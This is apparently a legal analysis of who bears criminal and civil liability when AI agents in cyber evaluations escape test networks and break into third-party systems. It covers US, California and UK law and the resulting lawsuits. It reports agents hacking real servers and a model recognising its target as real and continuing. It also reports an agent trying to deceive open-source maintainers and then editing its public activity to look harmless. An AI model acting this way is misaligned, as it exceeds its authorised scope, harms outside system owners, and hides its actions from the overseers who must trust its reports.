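The National Security Agency, an intelligence agency, helped with tests by CAISI's predecessor. If it ran an assessment itself, the exception might cover that assessment as the agency's own activity. Lawyers could argue either way about a test that CAISI ran with specialists borrowed from the agency. In both cases the activity would still have to be lawfully authorized, and approval to attack a simulated network doesn't extend to a third party's server.

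### What Van Buren decided

The Supreme Court narrowed the phrase "exceeds authorized access" in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, took money to look up a license plate in a police database. He had a valid login, but his department allowed searches only for police work. The Court held that he had not exceeded his authorized access, comparing authorization to a gate that is either up or down. As Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) summarizes the decision, a person exceeds authorized access by obtaining information from off-limits areas of a computer, such as restricted files or databases, but not by looking at permitted information for an improper purpose.

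This reading offers little defense for most of the agents that broke into systems in 2026, because they got past closed gates by guessing passwords, using other people's credentials or exploiting flaws. The harder case is the agent that avoided paying a state government's fee for public records. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held in *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn* (2022) that collecting publicly available data from a website is not access without authorization. Neither decision settles whether a payment page is a gate or only a condition on records that anyone may obtain.

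The Court in *Van Buren* also left open whether a gate has to be technical or whether a contract or written policy can serve as one. So if an agent in a consented test keeps using a working login after the agreed test window closes, it's unclear whether the evaluator has committed a crime or only broken its contract.

### Whose access is it?

Only a person can commit these offenses, so a prosecutor has to show that an agent's access was some person's access. The Ninth Circuit considered a version of that problem in *Amazon v. Perplexity*, decided on August 4, 2026. Perplexity, an AI company, makes the Comet browser, which includes an agent that can shop for its user. Amazon had told Perplexity that it didn't authorize such agents in its store. In March, a district court issued a preliminary injunction barring the agent from Amazon's site, but the Ninth Circuit vacated it because Amazon was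 unlikely to succeed on its CFAA claim.

The Act applies to "whoever" accesses a computer. The court read that word to mean a person and called the Assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, 2026). The Assistant takes screenshots of the user's browser, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions on where to go next. The court said it "cannot operate wholly independently" (quoted in Chat GPT Is Eating the World, *9th Circuit reverses injunction*, 2026). Because the user's browser communicated with Amazon and Perplexity's servers never did, the court concluded that the user had accessed Amazon's computers.

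The court also applied the rule of lenity, under which judges resolve doubts about a criminal statute in the defendant's favor. It worried that Amazon's theory could expose ordinary users to prosecution for having an agent shop for them. McCarthy notes that the court limited its ruling to "access" under the CFAA on the record before it and expressly set aside tort claims and other uses of agents.

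In an assessment, the evaluator gives the agent its task, and machines that the evaluator owns or rents connect to the victim's. There is no shopper between the agent and the company that runs it, so if the agent is a tool, the evaluator is the one using it. Although the ruling helped Perplexity, it therefore makes it easier to argue that an evaluator "accessed" the system its agent entered. Ropes & Gray similarly warns developers that a court may decide differently when an agent contacts a third party's servers directly.

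The reasoning could also lead a court to treat companies in the same test differently. When AISI runs OpenAI's model, AISI looks like the user, while OpenAI, the supplier, is closer to Perplexity's position. At Irregular, one company supplied the environment and another the model. A court would need to know who launched the agents and whose machines they ran on.

### What prosecutors must prove about knowledge

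Even if the evaluator accessed the system, the access is a crime only if it was intentional. According to CyberScoop's *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (2026), under the Justice Department's manual, prosecutors should be ready to show that the defendant knew at the time why the access was unauthorized. The manual is department policy, which defendants can't enforce in court, but it is consistent with the Supreme Court's reading of a similar law. In *Ruan v. United States* (2022), a case about doctors who prescribed opioids, the Court held that prosecutors had to prove a doctor knew or intended that the prescriptions were unauthorized.

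Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026) points to the doctrine of willful blindness, which lets a court treat someone as knowing a fact if they deliberately avoided confirming it. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), the Supreme Court held that willful blindness requires more than recklessness. The defendant must believe that the fact is highly probable and take deliberate steps to avoid learning it.

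### Two evaluators

Suppose two evaluators each run an agent that breaks into a stranger's server and reads its database. One evaluator believed its network was closed, as Anthropic did in the tests at Irregular. The other left internet access on with the model's safeguards off, as AISI did.

Apart from intent, which still has to be examined, the elements of (a)(2) come out the same way for both evaluators. The server is a protected computer. Each evaluator probably accessed it, because the agent was its tool. Nobody entitled to consent to the access had done so, and an agent that used a flaw or a stolen password bypassed a restriction on access. The agent obtained information when it read the database.

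Under the Justice Department's manual, the evaluator that believed its network was closed did not intentionally access a computer without authorization, even though it intended its agent to break into one. A prosecutor might argue that the evaluator was mistaken only about who owned the target, but that ownership is what made the access unauthorized, and the evaluator didn't know about it. Failing to check the network beforehand may be careless, but it isn't intentional unauthorized access. To prove willful blindness, prosecutors would need evidence such as an engineer strongly suspecting that the network was open and deciding not to check.

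An evaluator can lose this defense during a test. If someone watching the logs realizes that the server is real and lets the agent continue, then from then on the evaluator has the knowledge that the manual requires. Anthropic found its break-ins only when it reviewed old records, so the published facts don't raise that problem.

The evaluator with the open connection knew that its agents could reach real systems and that it had removed some controls that might have stopped an attack. That is good evidence of recklessness, which means going ahead despite a known and substantial risk. Intent generally requires the person to want the result or, on a broader view, to be practically certain that it will follow. AISI's written scope suggests that it wanted its agents to stay within the test.

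The case would be closer if an evaluator repeated such a test without changing anything. AISI's agents acted against real people, organizations or services in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8%. If every run carried that risk independently, the chance of another 122 runs passing without an incident would be less than one in 10,000. An evaluator who knew this would be almost certain that some agent would target a real party. The evaluator could still reply that not all of those actions were break-ins, and that it did not know which run would go wrong or whose computer an agent would enter. That reply has some merit because criminal trials concern particular acts against particular victims.

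OpenAI falls between these two evaluators. It intended its network to be closed, but after repeated warning signs it repaired the problems it had found and restarted its tests in July. A prosecutor could use this history to show that OpenAI knew an escape was possible, though the repairs are evidence that it was trying to prevent one.

The damage offenses also require proof of intent. Under (a)(5)(A), prosecutors have to show that the evaluator intended the damage, though they don't need to prove access. Under (a)(5)(B) and (C), they have to prove both intentional access and damage. An agent that only reads a database may not impair anything, but one that installs malware or changes settings probably does. Attempts are crimes too, as an older manual by the Justice Department's Computer Crime & Intellectual Property Section explains. But an attempt also requires intent to commit the crime,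 so AISI's unsuccessful attacks on an open-source project would be no easier to prosecute than a successful break-in.

### Is recklessness enough?

Three lawyers at Ballard Spahr think evaluators face more risk than this analysis suggests. In *AI Gone Rogue*, Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) argue that (a)(5)(B) already has a recklessness standard. On their theory, a company could violate it if it told a highly capable model to exploit software flaws, deliberately disabled the model's safeguards and left it some route to the internet.

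The clause applies to someone who "intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorization" and, as a result, "recklessly causes damage". Recklessness is enough for the damage, but the access must be intentional, as when someone deliberately breaks into a server and doesn't care whether it crashes. A company that recklessly allowed an intrusion does not meet that condition.

Cohen and colleagues rely partly on *United States v. Morris* (1991). Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a program in 1988 that copied itself from computer to computer and disabled many of them. An appeals court upheld his conviction although he hadn't meant to cause the damage. Like an AI agent, the program acted without further instructions from him, but Morris had designed it to enter other people's computers. His mistake was about how fast it would multiply. The case shows that prosecutors may not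 need to prove intent to cause damage when they can prove intent to gain access, but that intent is missing when a test agent breaks in.

The other case they cite, *Bowen v. Porsche Cars* (2021), has the same limitation. Porsche sent a software update to customers' cars, and one owner claimed it caused damage. The court found he had adequately alleged intent. But Porsche had chosen to send the update to those cars, whereas nobody at Anthropic chose to send an agent to the three companies its models entered.

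Prosecutors have a political reason to bring such a case. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, directs the attorney general to prioritize CFAA enforcement against people who use AI to access or damage computers illegally. As Alston & Bird points out, the order doesn't expand the CFAA, so prosecutors still have to prove the same elements.

Cohen and colleagues advise companies to record every decision to reduce safeguards, including the risk assessment and containment measures they relied on. This is sensible, but the record can help either side in court. A memo listing the ways an agent might escape shows that the company took the danger seriously, but also proves that it knew about the danger. How useful the memo is will depend on what the company did after writing it.

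### Would anyone bring charges?

Leonard Bailey, who used to head the cybersecurity unit in the Justice Department's computer crime section and helped develop its policy on good-faith security research, told CyberScoop that he "would not be looking at a CFAA charge" under current law. He also doubted that rewriting the CFAA for AI agents would help, since laws like it are supposed to be neutral about technology.

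Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing on September 30 that if you replaced "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the reports on the Hugging Face attack, you would have an indictment that included the defendant's confession. That's a fair description of what the agents did, but it doesn't solve the problem of intent. A company can be guilty through an employee only when the employee has the required mental state, which the law can then attribute to the company. The *Perplexity* ruling treats an agent as a tool, and a tool has no legally recognized intent to attribute. Treating the agent as a tool makes the evaluator responsible for the access, but it also leaves prosecutors without an employee whose intent they can use.

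Ohm seems to accept the difficulty. At the same hearing, he said that criminal law has a place but that the need to prove intent could limit hacking laws written for human offenders, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). He recommended that Congress make AI developers strictly liable, which would remove the need to prove fault.

Repeated incidents make recklessness much easier to prove. They establish intent only if the evaluator knew enough about its own setup to be practically certain of another break-in, or saw one happening and let it continue. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, told CyberScoop that the first company whose agents broke out could say it hadn't known they might, but that after several incidents no other company can. He is right that later evaluators can hardly claim surprise at what agents are capable of, but knowing that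 agents sometimes break in is different from knowing that this agent, in this test, will enter a system without permission.

Former federal prosecutors and officials disagree about how far current law reaches. Kiran Raj, a former senior Justice Department official, told the Associated Press that an agent's apparent intentions would be hard to attribute to the company that ran it. Michael Zweiback, a former head of the cybercrime section of the US attorney's office in Los Angeles, thought the department could use existing statutes against a company that tested its agents recklessly, and would have to decide whether to make an example of one. The Los Angeles Times carried the report, which includes both views, as *AI agents are hacking companies. Who’s legally responsible?*

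The FBI seems to have other priorities for now. Its director, Kash Patel, told a congressional hearing in September that the bureau needed to pursue people who created rogue models "with the intention to commit a criminal act". He was explaining how he would use limited resources, and his standard is narrower than that of the CFAA, which applies to anyone who intentionally breaks in, whatever they built their tools for. Attorney General Todd Blanche described a broader approach, saying that the Justice Department would investigate anyone associated with AI who violated criminal law. As of the Associated Press report in late September, the FBI had announced no investigation. The usual limit for bringing federal charges is five years, so a different administration could still bring charges over the events of July 2026 until the summer of 2031.

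### The AI Agent Accountability Act

On October 1, 2026, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would change the mental element. The bill uses "operator" for whoever runs an AI agent, so in an assessment the operator would normally be the evaluator rather than the organization whose system the agent entered.

According to MeriTalk, the bill would apply parts of the CFAA to operators that knowingly run an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage or loss. Prosecutors would have to prove that the operator knew it was running the agent, which an evaluator could hardly deny, but not that the operator intended the agent to enter the victim's system. Recklessness would become the main issue, as Ballard Spahr's lawyers believe it already is.

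That summary attributes the recklessness to the agent, but courts have no established way to decide whether software consciously disregarded a risk. Hawley's own account makes more sense. In an op-ed quoted in MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, he wrote that users would be liable "when they deploy the agents in a reckless way". Under that standard, a court would examine the evaluator's choices, including whether it checked the network and who was watching the agent.

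Developers would face a different standard, under which they would be criminally and civilly liable if they knew, or had reason to know, of an agent's hacking capabilities and failed to implement reasonable safeguards. "Had reason to know" is close to negligence, since it covers a developer that didn't know but should have. It's also broader than the plan Hawley described a few days before the announcement, which covered companies that know their agents are capable of crimes.

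The bill would make the two evaluators' precautions matter much more. An evaluator that believed its network was closed would have to show that the belief wasn't reckless, and a connection test before the run would be strong evidence. An evaluator that left internet access on would need to explain why and what other limits it used. Developers that run their own assessments would find it hard to deny knowing about their models' hacking capabilities, because the tests measure them. They would have to argue that a sealed network and close monitoring are reasonable safeguards even with the model's own filters switched off.

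The bill has not changed the law. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, describes it as introduced, and Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) still treated it as a proposal on November 9. If Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends on January 3, 2027, it will lapse, and the senators would have to introduce it again. Even if it passed, it couldn't criminalize the break-ins that prompted it, because the Constitution bars retroactive criminal laws.

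## Who can be sued, and under what law, when a test agent breaks in?

A company whose systems a test agent enters can sue without waiting for a prosecutor or Congress to act. It can sue the evaluator, the model's developer, a testing firm that supplied the environment, or several of them together. It has to show only that its case is more likely true than not, and some of the available laws don't require proof that anyone meant to break in. But the lawsuits made public so far come from state attorneys general and advocacy groups, not from the organizations whose systems the agents entered.

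### Damages under the federal hacking law

Subsection (g) of the CFAA lets anyone who suffers damage or loss from a violation sue for compensation or an injunction. Cohen and colleagues think companies harmed by test agents could sue under it on a theory of recklessness or foreseeability. But the claimant must prove a violation of the Act, and the offenses that fit a break-in require intentional access or intentional damage. The claimant must therefore prove intent, as a prosecutor would, but to a lower standard of proof.

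The claimant must also show one of five kinds of harm. For most companies the relevant one is a loss of at least $5,000 within a year, which can include the reasonable cost of investigating the break-in and restoring data. A few days' work by an outside security firm would usually cost that much. The other four are interference with medical care, physical injury, a threat to public health or safety, and damage to certain federal computers. Prosecutors can also rely on damage to ten or more computers, but civil claimants can't. The owners of the 15 machines that ran the malicious package from Anthropic's test would therefore most likely need to show the $5,000 loss.

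Subsection (g) also rules out claims for "the negligent design or manufacture of computer hardware, computer software, or firmware". That would probably defeat a CFAA claim that OpenAI had built a leaky test environment, but it wouldn't bar a state negligence suit on the same grounds, because it applies only to claims under the subsection. Claimants must sue within two years of the act or of discovering the damage.

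### California's hacking law

California's hacking law, Penal Code section 502, is easier for a claimant to use. The owner or lessee of a computer or its data can sue over any damage or loss, with no $5,000 minimum. Compensation includes the cost of checking whether the intruder altered anything, and the court can award attorney's fees. Claimants have three years to sue.

One clause covers anyone who "knowingly and without permission accesses or causes to be accessed" a computer. An evaluator that launches an agent fits "causes to be accessed" well, so a claimant could avoid much of the argument in the *Perplexity* case over whose access it was. The claimant would still have to prove that the evaluator acted "knowingly", which in California's penal code generally means that it knew the relevant facts, whether or not it knew that the conduct was illegal. As under the CFAA, an evaluator that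 wrongly believed its network was closed would lack that knowledge, unless it saw its agent enter someone else's server and let it continue.

Under Civil Code section 1714.46, in force since January 1, 2026, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system can't defend against such a claim by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The section can apply both to a model's developer and to an outside evaluator that runs the model.

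However, section 1714.46 doesn't create liability. The claimant still has to prove every element of the underlying claim, and the defendant can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. In a section 502 case, OpenAI couldn't argue that its agents, and not the company, were responsible for the attack on Hugging Face, but it could argue that nobody at OpenAI knew the agents were entering Hugging Face's computers. Both arguments rely on much the same facts, and courts will have to decide where the forbidden argument ends and the permitted one begins.

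An agent's written reasoning may not settle whether the company running it is liable. Claude Opus 4.7 identified its target as real and continued, but section 1714.46 doesn't attribute a model's apparent knowledge to the company running it. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler points out that an agent's awareness that it is acting on real systems may affect how investigators judge foreseeability and supervision, but doesn't resolve any legal standard of intent.

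Causation will be easier to prove for the Hugging Face attack than in some other cases, because OpenAI has published a detailed account linking its agents to the attack. A company that had already exposed its password to the internet would find it harder to separate the costs the agent caused from the costs of its own mistake.

### Negligence

A claimant in negligence must show that the defendant owed it a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and caused harm for which the law allows compensation, but doesn't need to prove knowledge. Courts consider foreseeability when they decide whether a duty exists and how much care it requires. Foreseeability is a difficult issue for OpenAI because it had several warnings before it restarted its tests in July. A claimant suing over Anthropic's earliest incident, in April, would have fewer warnings to cite and would probably focus on the failure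 to check the network.

Damage may be harder to establish. In negligence cases, American courts are reluctant to award damages for financial losses when the defendant has injured nobody and damaged no property. In *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), the California Supreme Court refused to let businesses recover income they had lost after a gas leak drove away nearby residents. A company that had to rebuild its servers could argue that the agent damaged its property. A company that paid investigators only to learn that nothing was missing would have a weaker case. Section 502 covers the cost of that investigation, but only if the defendant acted knowingly, so the victim of a careless intrusion that damaged nothing could be unable to recover under either law.

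The older tort of trespass to chattels, which protects movable property, has a similar limit. In *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), the California Supreme Court held that a former employee's mass emails weren't a trespass because they neither damaged Intel's computers nor impaired how they worked. An agent that only reads a database may not do enough harm to meet that test either.

### Breach of a platform's terms

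When an agent misuses an online service, Lowenstein Sandler thinks breach of contract may be the most immediate claim. In the AISI case, GitHub confirmed that the agent's activity had violated its terms. A platform suing for breach doesn't usually have to prove intent or carelessness, but it must show that the evaluator agreed to the terms. Agreement is less clear when an agent opened the account and no person read the terms. California's electronic transactions law helps the platform because it allows software acting for a party to form a contract even if nobody reviews what the software does.

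A contract claim belongs to the platform, so it is little help to the maintainers AISI's agent tried to deceive. They might claim misrepresentation, but they would normally have to show that they relied on a false statement and lost something as a result, and the maintainer who refused the malicious code did neither.

As part of the UK government, AISI also has protection that a company lacks, because the Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act generally bars American courts from hearing suits against foreign governments. The Act's exception for injuries and property damage in the United States doesn't cover claims of misrepresentation or deceit, though claimants could try the exception for commercial activity. CAISI has immunity as part of the US government. The Federal Tort Claims Act allows some negligence suits against the government but excludes claims over many decisions that involve policy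 judgment.

### When the victim doesn't sue

California's Unfair Competition Law, section 17200 of the Business and Professions Code, prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. A practice can be "unlawful" because it violates another statute, so a claimant can rely on section 502 of the Penal Code without owning the computer that the agent entered. Private claimants must have lost money or property because of the practice. They can obtain an injunction or the return of money, but not damages. The state attorney general does not have to show such a loss and can also seek civil penalties.

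A public nuisance is a substantial and unreasonable interference with a right the public shares. The usual examples are blocked roads and polluted rivers, but governments have also used the doctrine against manufacturers. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeals court held paint companies liable for promoting lead paint for use inside homes when they knew it was dangerous. In a case about an AI test, the parties would likely dispute whether the security of many separate computers is a public right or a collection of private ones.

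Four lawsuits now use the 2026 incidents as evidence. SpaceXSI, a defendant in one of them, is SpaceX's AI division.

| Suit | Filed | Main claims | Main orders sought | Latest known step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Florida v. OpenAI and Sam Altman | June 1, 2026; injunction motion September 28 | Misrepresenting ChatGPT's safety; harm to children | No new models without safeguards approved by a third party | Motion still pending in mid-November |
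| LASST v. OpenAI | September 29, 2026 | Unfair competition, relying partly on section 502 | An end to unauthorized access and unsafe development practices | Complaint |
| Four nonprofits v. Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXSI | November 12, 2026 | Unfair competition, relying partly on public nuisance | No models more capable than each company's current best | Complaint |
| California v. OpenAI | November 16, 2026 | Unfair competition; public nuisance | Changes to testing, civil penalties, surrender of profits | Complaint; no reported ruling or settlement |

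### LASST and the question of standing

The nonprofit law group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) has not, as far as it knows, been hacked by an autonomous agent, according to California Political Review's *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (2026). Its founder, Tyler Whitmer, decided to sue OpenAI after Hugging Face indicated that it wouldn't and Nvidia announced an agreement to buy Hugging Face.

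According to Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, LASST alleges that OpenAI's agents "knowingly" accessed Hugging Face without permission, and that employees or officers caused this "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness". The first allegation would help LASST only if a court treated the agents' knowledge as OpenAI's. To support the second, LASST points to OpenAI's decisions to disable cyber safeguards and to give agents tasks they couldn't solve as intended, but those decisions are better evidence of recklessness than of knowledge.

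The court may first have to decide whether LASST can sue at all. According to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face*, the group claims the attack forced it to divert resources from its normal work to educating regulators, civil society and the public. The California Supreme Court accepted a similar theory in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023). It held that an organization can count staff time spent responding to a practice that threatens its existing mission as an injury, provided the work is separate from preparing the lawsuit.

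That decision gives LASST a reasonable argument. OpenAI could reply that warning people about dangerous technology is LASST's normal work, or that LASST, a group of lawyers, was in practice preparing to sue. Federal courts have become less receptive to such claims since *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), in which the US Supreme Court held that an organization can't gain standing simply by spending money to oppose a defendant's actions. California courts don't have to follow that rule. OpenAI has called the suit "completely without merit", a statement that doesn't specifically address standing.

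Public Citizen, a consumer group, and the three other nonprofits that sued five developers in November also claim to have diverted resources, according to Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*. Athrappully (2026) reports in *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* that they cite California's law against the autonomy defense. But they are asking for much more than LASST is. A court could order a company to keep its test agents off other people's computers without stopping it from building better models, so the nonprofits will have to show why a narrower order wouldn't be enough.

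### California's case against OpenAI

California Attorney General Rob Bonta doesn't have LASST's standing problem. In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, he alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He also alleges that OpenAI misled customers and the public by claiming to test its models in secure environments with robust monitoring.

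The deception claim may be the easier one to prove. The state would compare OpenAI's public statements with what it did, and wouldn't need to show that anyone at the company knew of the break-in at the time. OpenAI has conceded that its reasoning monitor wasn't running on the tests. Whether it had promised to run the monitor on them depends on the wording of its earlier statements and on how people would have understood them.

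Bonta also alleges that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that these are cases the company reported, not 80 separately confirmed cyberattacks. The state seeks up to $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted 80 violations against each of the two named OpenAI entities, the penalties would total at most $400,000. Penalties for deceptive statements can be far larger. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for thousands of misleading communications about pelvic mesh.

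OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* that the suit appeared to single the company out over a problem every major AI lab had identified. That is a complaint about fairness more than a legal defense, since other companies' incidents don't make OpenAI's lawful. Those incidents could still help OpenAI argue that its precautions were normal for the industry. Bonta may take action against other companies too. He said in September that his office was also examining Anthropic, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*.

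### Florida and the regulators

Florida filed its original case in June, before the Hugging Face attack, and it concerned ChatGPT. In September, Attorney General James Uthmeier added the break-ins to that case by moving for a temporary injunction, citing the attacks on Hugging Face, RubyGems and an Australian government website. The National Law Review describes this as a new suit, but Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* reports that it is a motion in the June case.

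OpenAI responded that it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards, and that AI policies should apply to the whole industry. The judge will have to decide whether attacks by research models justify an order in a lawsuit about a consumer product. Florida's best link between the attacks and the product is probably its claim that OpenAI misrepresented how safe its technology was.

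Other states are still gathering information. In August, Iowa led a coalition of 15 states that demanded transparency from OpenAI, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026). Alabama, a coalition member, followed with a subpoena, which its Attorney General announced on August 21 in *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026).

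An official of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed to Reuters on September 30 that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other labs. The FTC can enforce a general ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. To prove that a practice is unfair, it must show that the practice causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that benefits don't outweigh. It usually can't fine a company for a first violation of the ban, but it can obtain an order and seek penalties if the company violates that order.

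### Dividing the loss between a developer and a testing firm

None of the four suits names Irregular as a defendant. If a company whose systems Anthropic's models entered sued both Anthropic and Irregular for negligence in California, and both were at fault, each would generally be liable for all of the company's economic loss, so it could collect from whichever defendant could pay. Anthropic and Irregular would then divide the cost as their contract provided or, if the contract didn't address this, in proportion to their fault.

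A contract can divide the cost through warranties and indemnities. A warranty is a promise that something is true, for example that the test environment has no internet connection. If the promise is false, the other party can usually claim its losses without proving carelessness. An indemnity is a promise to cover the other party's losses from certain events, such as claims by outsiders. Contracts often cap the amount owed under both. If a victim recovers $3 million from the developer, and the testing firm has agreed to cover such claims up to its fee of $500,000, the developer bears the other $2.5 million.

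The wording of any indemnity would matter in the Irregular cases, because in the Opus 4.7 runs Irregular's environment and the behavior of Anthropic's model both contributed to the break-ins. If Irregular had agreed to cover failures of the environment, and Anthropic had agreed to cover its model's behavior, each could claim that the other's promise applied to the same break-in.

Neither company has published the contract, so it isn't known which of them promised to isolate the network, whether either had to check that it was isolated, or whether the contract includes an indemnity or a cap on liability. The terms of Irregular's contracts with OpenAI, Meta and Google are also unknown. OpenAI's published Daybreak terms apply to its customers and don't show what it agreed with a firm it hired. The companies might resolve any dispute in private arbitration, leaving no public record of who paid.

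In such a dispute, each company would need its own records. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler warns that the evidence may be spread among parties with conflicting interests, and that an agent can change it. AISI's agent edited its earlier public activity to make it look harmless. The firm recommends checking whether an organization could reconstruct an agent's instructions, credentials and approvals from records alone, and whether those records would still exist 90 days later.

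A smaller testing firm may need insurance to pay a judgment. Professional liability policies typically cover mistakes in a firm's services, while cyber policies may cover investigation costs and some claims by outsiders. Under California law, insurers can't cover losses from an insured party's willful acts, but they can cover negligence. A claimant that proves a knowing violation of section 502 might therefore win a larger judgment but lose access to the insurance money, so it has good reason to claim negligence as well.

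Anthropic discussed both liability and insurance when it registered to sell shares in November. It disclosed that four of its models had hacked into third-party systems, according to NDTV's *Bioweapons, Blackmail, Risks To Humanity In Anthropic's Pre-IPO Warning*. It also said that legal doctrines based on human decisions remain unsettled when an automated system causes injury, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Its AI Could Blackmail Humans*. Athrappully reports that Anthropic also warned in the filing that the entire insurance industry might be unable to underwrite a catastrophic AI incident. That warning concerns disasters far larger than the break-ins by Anthropic's models at three outside organizations, where the known damage looks more like that of an ordinary hacking claim.

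## How do other countries' hacking laws treat evaluators?

Hacking laws in Britain, the EU and Australia also depend on permission and intent. An evaluator that honestly believed its agent was attacking a test network has probably committed no crime under any of these laws. They differ more over an evaluator that knew its agent might go beyond the test network, because some European legal systems treat accepting a risk as a form of intent. A few countries also excuse uninvited testers who follow certain rules, although several of those rules would be hard for an AI agent to meet.

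### The UK's Computer Misuse Act

Four offenses in the Computer Misuse Act 1990 matter most to an evaluator.

| Section | What the person does | What the person must know or intend | Maximum sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Makes a computer do something in order to gain access to a program or data | Intends to gain access and knows that it is unauthorized | 2 years |
| 3 | Does an unauthorized act in relation to a computer | Knows the act is unauthorized, and intends to impair a computer, program or data or is reckless about doing so | 10 years |
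| 3ZA | Does an unauthorized act that causes or seriously risks major damage to human welfare, the environment, the economy or national security | Knows the act is unauthorized, and intends the damage or is reckless about it | 14 years, or life in the gravest cases |
| 3A | Makes, supplies or obtains a tool, including software | Intends it for one of the offenses above; a supplier need only believe that such use is likely | 2 years |

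Under section 17 of Britain's Computer Misuse Act, access is unauthorized unless the person is entitled to control access "of the kind in question" or has consent from someone who is. The House of Lords applied this wording strictly in *Ex parte Allison* (1999). An American Express employee was allowed to open the customer accounts assigned to her, but she opened others and passed on the details. That access was unauthorized even though her login worked. In Britain, a written limit can therefore be enough to make access unauthorized, while the US Supreme Court left that question open in *Van Buren*. If a hospital lets an agent read its admissions records, reading the payroll is still unauthorized, even if the same password opens both.

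### Applying the Act to AISI's runs

In July 2026, AISI's agents tried to plant malicious code in an open-source project. The clearest case of access to someone else's computer came when a member of the public ran the code in isolation and an agent briefly got in. That person had agreed to run a suspicious program, which isn't the same as consenting to let an agent into the computer.

Section 1 also requires that the accused intended unauthorized access and knew it was unauthorized. AISI's staff told the agents to attack named test networks, and AISI was entitled to authorize those attacks. Lowenstein Sandler notes that AISI can't yet say when, if ever, the agents understood that they were dealing with real people, but section 1 concerns what a person knew.

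Under the Act, the person must have that knowledge when they cause the computer to act. If an employee launches an agent innocently and later sees it enter a stranger's machine, a prosecutor has to identify what the employee then did to cause the access. Approving the agent's next step would be enough. Watching is harder to classify, but in *R v Miller* (1983) the House of Lords upheld the conviction of a man who accidentally set a mattress on fire, noticed and moved to another room. A court might apply the same reasoning to someone who started an agent and then declined to stop it. AISI's staff stopped the runs within about an hour of noticing something wrong.

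Section 3 fits the malicious code better, since the code was meant to interfere with other people's software. AISI could point out that open-source projects invite strangers to propose changes, but that invitation probably doesn't cover disguised malware. In *DPP v Lennon* (2006), a teenager had sent his former employer about five million emails, and the court held that the implied consent to receive email didn't cover a flood meant to disrupt the system. Under section 3, though, recklessness is enough only for the impairment. Prosecutors would still have to prove that someone at AISI knew the act was unauthorized, so the recklessness argument faces the same obstacle as it does under American law.

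Section 3A could apply to developers that supply models to AISI with their cyber classifiers switched off, because a model is a program and a supplier commits an offense if it believes that someone is likely to use the program for hacking crimes. After July 2026, a developer might well expect an agent to enter a real system during a test. But an unintended break-in by an agent usually isn't a crime, because no person has the necessary knowledge. The developer would therefore commit the offense only if it believed that someone at the institute was likely to misuse the model on purpose.

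### Does a government institute have special protection?

Section 10 preserves any other law that authorizes or requires the conduct. Police forces and intelligence agencies rely on such laws when they hack suspects' devices under a warrant. AISI is part of a government department, but it can't apply for those warrants.

AISI also lacks a statute setting out its powers. Lord Tarassenko has proposed three amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill linked to statutory powers for the institute, according to Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*. Even if Parliament accepted them, section 10 would protect only conduct the new law authorized, and a power to test AI models wouldn't by itself permit the institute to enter a third party's computer.

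The Crown, meaning the state as a legal entity, is difficult to prosecute because courts presume that an Act doesn't bind it unless the Act says so or clearly implies it. AISI's employees couldn't safely rely on that presumption, because Section 10 would have little purpose if people working for the state were already exempt. Critics quoted by The Record say the government has acknowledged in meetings that the Act constrains the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which is part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ. AISI has weaker legal powers than the NCSC, so it is unlikely to have more freedom.

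### The stalled promise of a researcher defense

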